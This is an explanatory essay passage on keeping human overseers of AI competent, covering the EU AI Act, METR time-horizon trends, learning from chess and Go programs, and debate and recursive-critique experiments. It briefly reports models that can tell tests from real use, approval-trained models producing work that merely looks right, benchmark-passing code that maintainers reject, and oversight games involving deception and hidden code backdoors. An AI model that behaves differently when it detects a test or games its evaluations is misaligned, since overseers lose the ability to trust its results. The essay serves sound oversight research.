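Two articles of the EU's AI Act deal with overseers' competence. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the outputs, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

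An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to Sánchez, the second group includes most medical devices with AI. Employers therefore have some time to find out what keeps their overseers competent.

Neither article specifies a competence test or how often to repeat one. An organisation might send its overseers on a course, file the certificates and never check their skills again. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had recent training, but bad advice still lowered their scores. All the pilots in the simulator study had learned to navigate by radio beacon, but most made serious errors when they had to do it.

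According to Casner and colleagues, US aviation rules also bar pilots from flying on instruments alone if they have not flown for six months. An employer could similarly stop overseers from approving high-risk outputs if they have not done the underlying task unaided for some months. The employer would also need to test overseers on faults they had not practised, since the pilots who had practised with puzzling instruments did no better when their instruments failed.

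## Whether human learning can keep pace with stronger models

Practice may keep an overseer's skills from fading, but the overseer can still fall behind if AI systems improve faster. The length of software tasks that AI can complete is growing about tenfold a year, much faster than people learn. Chess and Go players have learned from far stronger programs without catching up to them. One proposal is to have people judge AI critics instead of AI outputs. This raised accuracy in experiments, but much of the gain came from combining several opinions, and the experiments did not test whether the work keeps people skilled.

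### How fast the tasks are growing

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon". A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Over a year, that is growth of

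2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

or tenfold. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

The growth rate of models' time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data with different assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case, but one plausible error in the human times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

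Suppose checking a task takes a tenth as long as doing it. An overseer would need 2.7 hours to check a 27-hour task. After another year of growth at the same pace, tasks would be 270 hours long and each check would take 27 hours. To keep each check at 2.7 hours, the overseer would have to become ten times faster. Gains from human practice are much smaller than that. The senior patent lawyers, for example, gained less than half a standard deviation in three months with AI.

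But the effort needed to check a task may not grow in step with the effort needed to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of its tasks are self-contained and well specified, and that a computer can score the results. For tasks like these, good tests might check a hundred hours of programming in minutes. Experts may never agree on whether a one-page answer about mental health is right, even though it takes far less time to write.

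Automatic scores can also make the checker's job look easier than it is. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study in which the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI agents' code that had passed a benchmark's tests. Thomas Kwa's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) adds that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. A person may have to step in half as often, but the remaining failures will probably be more complex and take longer to fix.

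Tenfold rises in the length of tasks AI can complete also represent unequal steps in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty climbed steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks.

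People can still find faults in the best models' work on some kinds of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. In both cases the judges knew the work well and what they wanted from it.

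To tell whether its overseers are keeping up, an employer needs a more direct measure than the time horizon. Each time it adopts a new model, it could record how long overseers take to review each output and how many seeded errors they catch. The seeded errors should come from mistakes the new model has made.

### Learning from programs that always win

AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, became far stronger than any person. In one position, most players would use a rook to press the attack on the enemy king. AlphaZero instead moved its queen away to regroup on the other side of the board, the only plan that kept its advantage. A reviewer who did not know the idea would probably have marked the best move as a mistake.

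Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach such ideas to four grandmasters who held or had held world championship titles. The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal workings for patterns behind its plans. They kept only patterns that an earlier version of the program could learn from examples and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. Fewer than 2% of the candidates met both criteria, though many of the rest were probably already known to people or applied to only one position.

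The grandmasters tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 ideas and got worse on two. The study had no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that studying the solutions may simply have primed the players to look for odd moves.

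Even if the learning was real, it has limits as a model for oversight. Some of the best players in the world still missed more than half of the new puzzles. The study counted a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so the players learned to agree with the program more often, whereas an overseer has to know when to disagree.

Go offers evidence from many more players. *Computers and chess masters* recounts that Choi and colleagues found the quality of professional-level decisions fairly stable until a strong free program came out in early 2017. Quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points above its earlier level in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. Shin and colleagues found that Korean army players without access to such a program did not improve significantly, while players with access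 did, which is good evidence that the programs caused the improvement.

Go players did more than memorise the programs' moves. In a 2023 study, Shin and colleagues found that novel moves became associated with better decisions once the programs appeared. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* cites their finding that players tried many more new openings between 2018 and 2021. But people also copied the programs, and *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often they choose the same move as a program.

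The players remained far behind. Go ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated *d* points below an opponent should score

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game. No person has been rated above 3,900, while the program AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. With a gap of 1,285 points, the best human player would expect to win about one game in 1,600.

### Why games are a favourable case

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,155 people that suggests what it takes for people to learn a strategy from a machine and pass it on. Participants chose ten moves through a network of links worth different numbers of points. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points to reach links worth 400. People dislike losses, and only one of the 600 participants in all-human groups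 discovered this strategy, while a simple learning program found it in under five minutes.

In 15 other groups, the researchers put three of these programs into the first "generation" only. People in each later generation saw the average scores of candidates from the previous one and chose one to learn from. In nine of the 15 groups, people in every later generation used the best strategy. In the other six, it died out. About 30% to 50% of the people in each generation could also describe the strategy in writing, which shows that many understood it.

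It helped that the strategy was hard to find, easy to learn and visibly better than the alternatives. In pilot tests, people could not learn strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves. In computer simulations, good strategies did not spread when learners could not tell which players were doing well.

Chess and Go meet these conditions unusually well. Every game has a clear result, a player can get through thousands of games, and a program can assess any position immediately. Losing a practice game has no serious consequences. The programs are also designed to win, not to impress the person studying them. By contrast, a model trained on people's approval is rewarded for work that looks right, so someone who studies its outputs may learn to admire the wrong things.

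Most overseers have none of these advantages. A lawyer who reads an unusual clause from a stronger AI cannot try out the contract a thousand times to see whether the clause works. Mathematics may be closer to chess, because a reader can check a proof step by step or have a computer do so. But a computer's confirmation that a proof is valid, like the result of a chess game, does not explain the idea behind it. It is also unclear whether mathematicians who study AI proofs get better at judging new ones.

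### Judging critiques of critiques

If outputs become too hard to judge directly, people could instead judge AI critiques of those outputs. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) asked whether critiques are easier to judge than outputs, and whether critiques of critiques are easier still. Suppose two models disagree about a geometry problem, and two critics then disagree about where the faulty step is. A person who could not solve the problem may still be able to check the steps the critics point to.

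Thirty-two graduates, most of them experienced in labelling data, answered multiple-choice questions from five Chinese exams covering subjects such as English, mathematics and logic. Some answered alone, some first saw two people's answers, and some also saw two critiques of those answers. The table averages the results over the five exams. The last three methods took roughly the same total effort.

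| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| One person answers alone | 64% |
| One person judges two answers | 76% |
| Five people answer alone and vote | 76% |
| People who have each judged two answers vote | 79% |
| One person judges two answers and two critiques | 80% |

Most of the improvement therefore came from using several people's work. Judging critiques was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than taking a vote among first-level judges, a difference of one question on a 64-question exam. On the two exams where the researchers added another level, accuracy rose again, and the margin over voting was somewhat larger.

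They then repeated the exercise with answers and critiques from two AI models, on harder questions that the models answered better than the people did.

| Exam and model | Person alone | Model alone | Person judges answers | Person judges critiques | One level higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 44% | 46% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 44% | 63% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
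| English, smaller model | 34% | 52% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| English, larger model | 34% | 66% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

People did much better with the AI's work than alone, and usually a little better than the AI. But the extra levels did not reliably help, and in three of the four rows accuracy fell at the last step. Because there were so few questions, each figure has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The models were also far weaker than current ones, so the results are weak evidence about people who are very far behind the AI.

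Wen, Lou and colleagues also had models critique their own answers and then critique those critiques. When both original answers were wrong, a mid-sized model acting as critic found the right answer only 1.1% of the time, and higher levels of critique did hardly any better. Extra rounds of critique can settle a disagreement but may add nothing when all the original answers are wrong.

### Weaker judges and stronger debaters

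Researchers can study how far a judge may lag behind the model it judges by using a weak AI model as the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles and argued for its solution. A critic, also a strong model, then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct.

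Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of strong and weak models, and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the gain came from the judge approving fewer wrong answers. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairings without a gain, judges checked much less after seeing a critique and treated the objection itself as evidence. This explanation is only a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings, and both kinds of task have answers a computer can verify. Human judges may behave differently, but the failure to check closely resembles automation bias.

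A judge can apparently gain from debate even when it is much weaker than the debaters. One such judge could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles itself, while its debater solved 62.5%. This may be because testing a proposed solution against a puzzle's examples is easier than coming up with a solution. If the same is true of people, overseers may not need to be able to do everything the AI can do, as long as they can test its claims.

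Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the strength of the systems and how often oversight succeeds. They tested four games: debate, the deception game Mafia, a war game and a search for hidden backdoors in code. According to a summary by Elasky and colleagues, oversight worked less often in every game as the overseen system became stronger, though debate had the highest success rate for the same gap in Elo rating between the overseer and the overseen system.

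The study covers nested oversight, in which a weaker overseer supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises the next. Each step is easier than one large jump, but the chance of failure can grow with each added step. For example, if each step works 90% of the time and failures are independent, a chain of three works 0.9³, or about 73%, of the time. If the person at the bottom of the chain becomes more skilled, the chain could need fewer steps, but that person would still have to keep improving as the model at the top gets stronger.

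### The skills that higher-level work leaves out

Someone who judges critics practises comparing arguments, noticing when a critic avoids a point, and choosing which claim to check. The critics predict what a good answer would contain and search for the first wrong step, so the person no longer practises the parts of critique most likely to keep them familiar with the underlying task.

Wen, Lou and colleagues think that higher-level critique is easier partly because it moves attention from specific details to general principles. This could hinder learning, because people who no longer read the details have less chance to learn to recognize errors in them, and may eventually be unable to tell which critic is right about them. The experiment did not test whether the graduates became better or worse at answering questions alone.

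The researchers compare the arrangement to a manager who evaluates staff assessments instead of reading every document. Many managers can do this because they once did the work themselves. Their successors may not have that experience, like the successors of the former manual operators in Bainbridge's plants.

An employer could guard against this by giving overseers some outputs without critiques and asking them to find the faults themselves. It could also plant cases in which both critics approve a faulty output or agree on the wrong fault, which an overseer who only settles disagreements would miss. How often overseers catch these cases would show whether they can still contribute something the critics do not.

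### Should AI take over the checking?

There is a serious case for handing oversight to AI and letting human checking skills lapse. AI already does some of this work better than people do, as Anthropic's classifier did with dangerous commands. A modest practice programme adds about a quarter to the time an overseer spends checking, and even a successful one may leave people further behind the models each year. AI overseers do not get tired, and developers can improve them along with the models they check. People have also given up other skills without much harm. For example, most of the 747 pilots made serious errors when navigating by radio beacon, which they almost never have to do.

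This argument is strongest for routine work with clear answers and weaker where nobody can easily tell whether the AI overseer is right. Anthropic could evaluate its classifier only because someone had decided in advance which commands were dangerous. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing whether a critic beats the judge before relying on the critic, which also requires problems with known answers. In law or medicine, those answers usually come from human experts.

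Tests of AI overseers may also become less trustworthy. METR's *Notes* report a November 2026 study by Girit, Hariharan and Shor, who found that recent models can increasingly tell tests of alignment from tests of capability, often because something in the test looks fake. An AI overseer that can tell a fault was planted might catch it but miss similar faults in ordinary work.

However, testing AI overseers takes far fewer people than checking every output, so the need for testing is a reason to keep a small group of experts in practice, not everyone who now reviews contracts or code. If a task is beyond every human expert, the experts cannot supply the right answers for the test. They could only test the AI overseer on easier problems and hope that the results carry over.

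People who are worse than AI at finding faults can still help if they miss different ones. Suppose AI checkers miss 10 of every 100 faults, and a person working alone would miss 60. If the person's misses are unrelated to the AI's, the person will catch four of the 10 faults that got past the AI. If the person has learned to look only where the AI looks, they may catch none.

The comparison of human and ChatGPT code reviews suggests that people and AI notice different things, at least with older models. AI checkers built on the same model or trained on similar data may be more likely to miss the same problems. Learning from AI could therefore make people more skilled but less useful as a second opinion, especially if their judgments become more like the AI's, as Go players' moves did. This is another reason for overseers to do some work without AI and for employers not to train them only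 on AI critiques.

People also have to decide what the AI should aim for, since a better critic cannot settle disagreements like the one among the statistics tutors. Setting aims takes a different skill from finding faults, so this need does not justify keeping every reviewer in practice. But people who no longer know the work may set aims badly. For example, a client who has never heard of automatic renewal will not think to tell an AI to avoid it.

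An employer can check how much its human overseers still add by counting the real faults they catch in outputs the AI checkers have approved. If the count stays close to zero through several new models, while the same people still catch most planted faults that the AI misses, there is probably little left for them to find, and their time would be better spent on other work. If they also miss the planted faults, the count may be low only because they have lost the skill to find faults.
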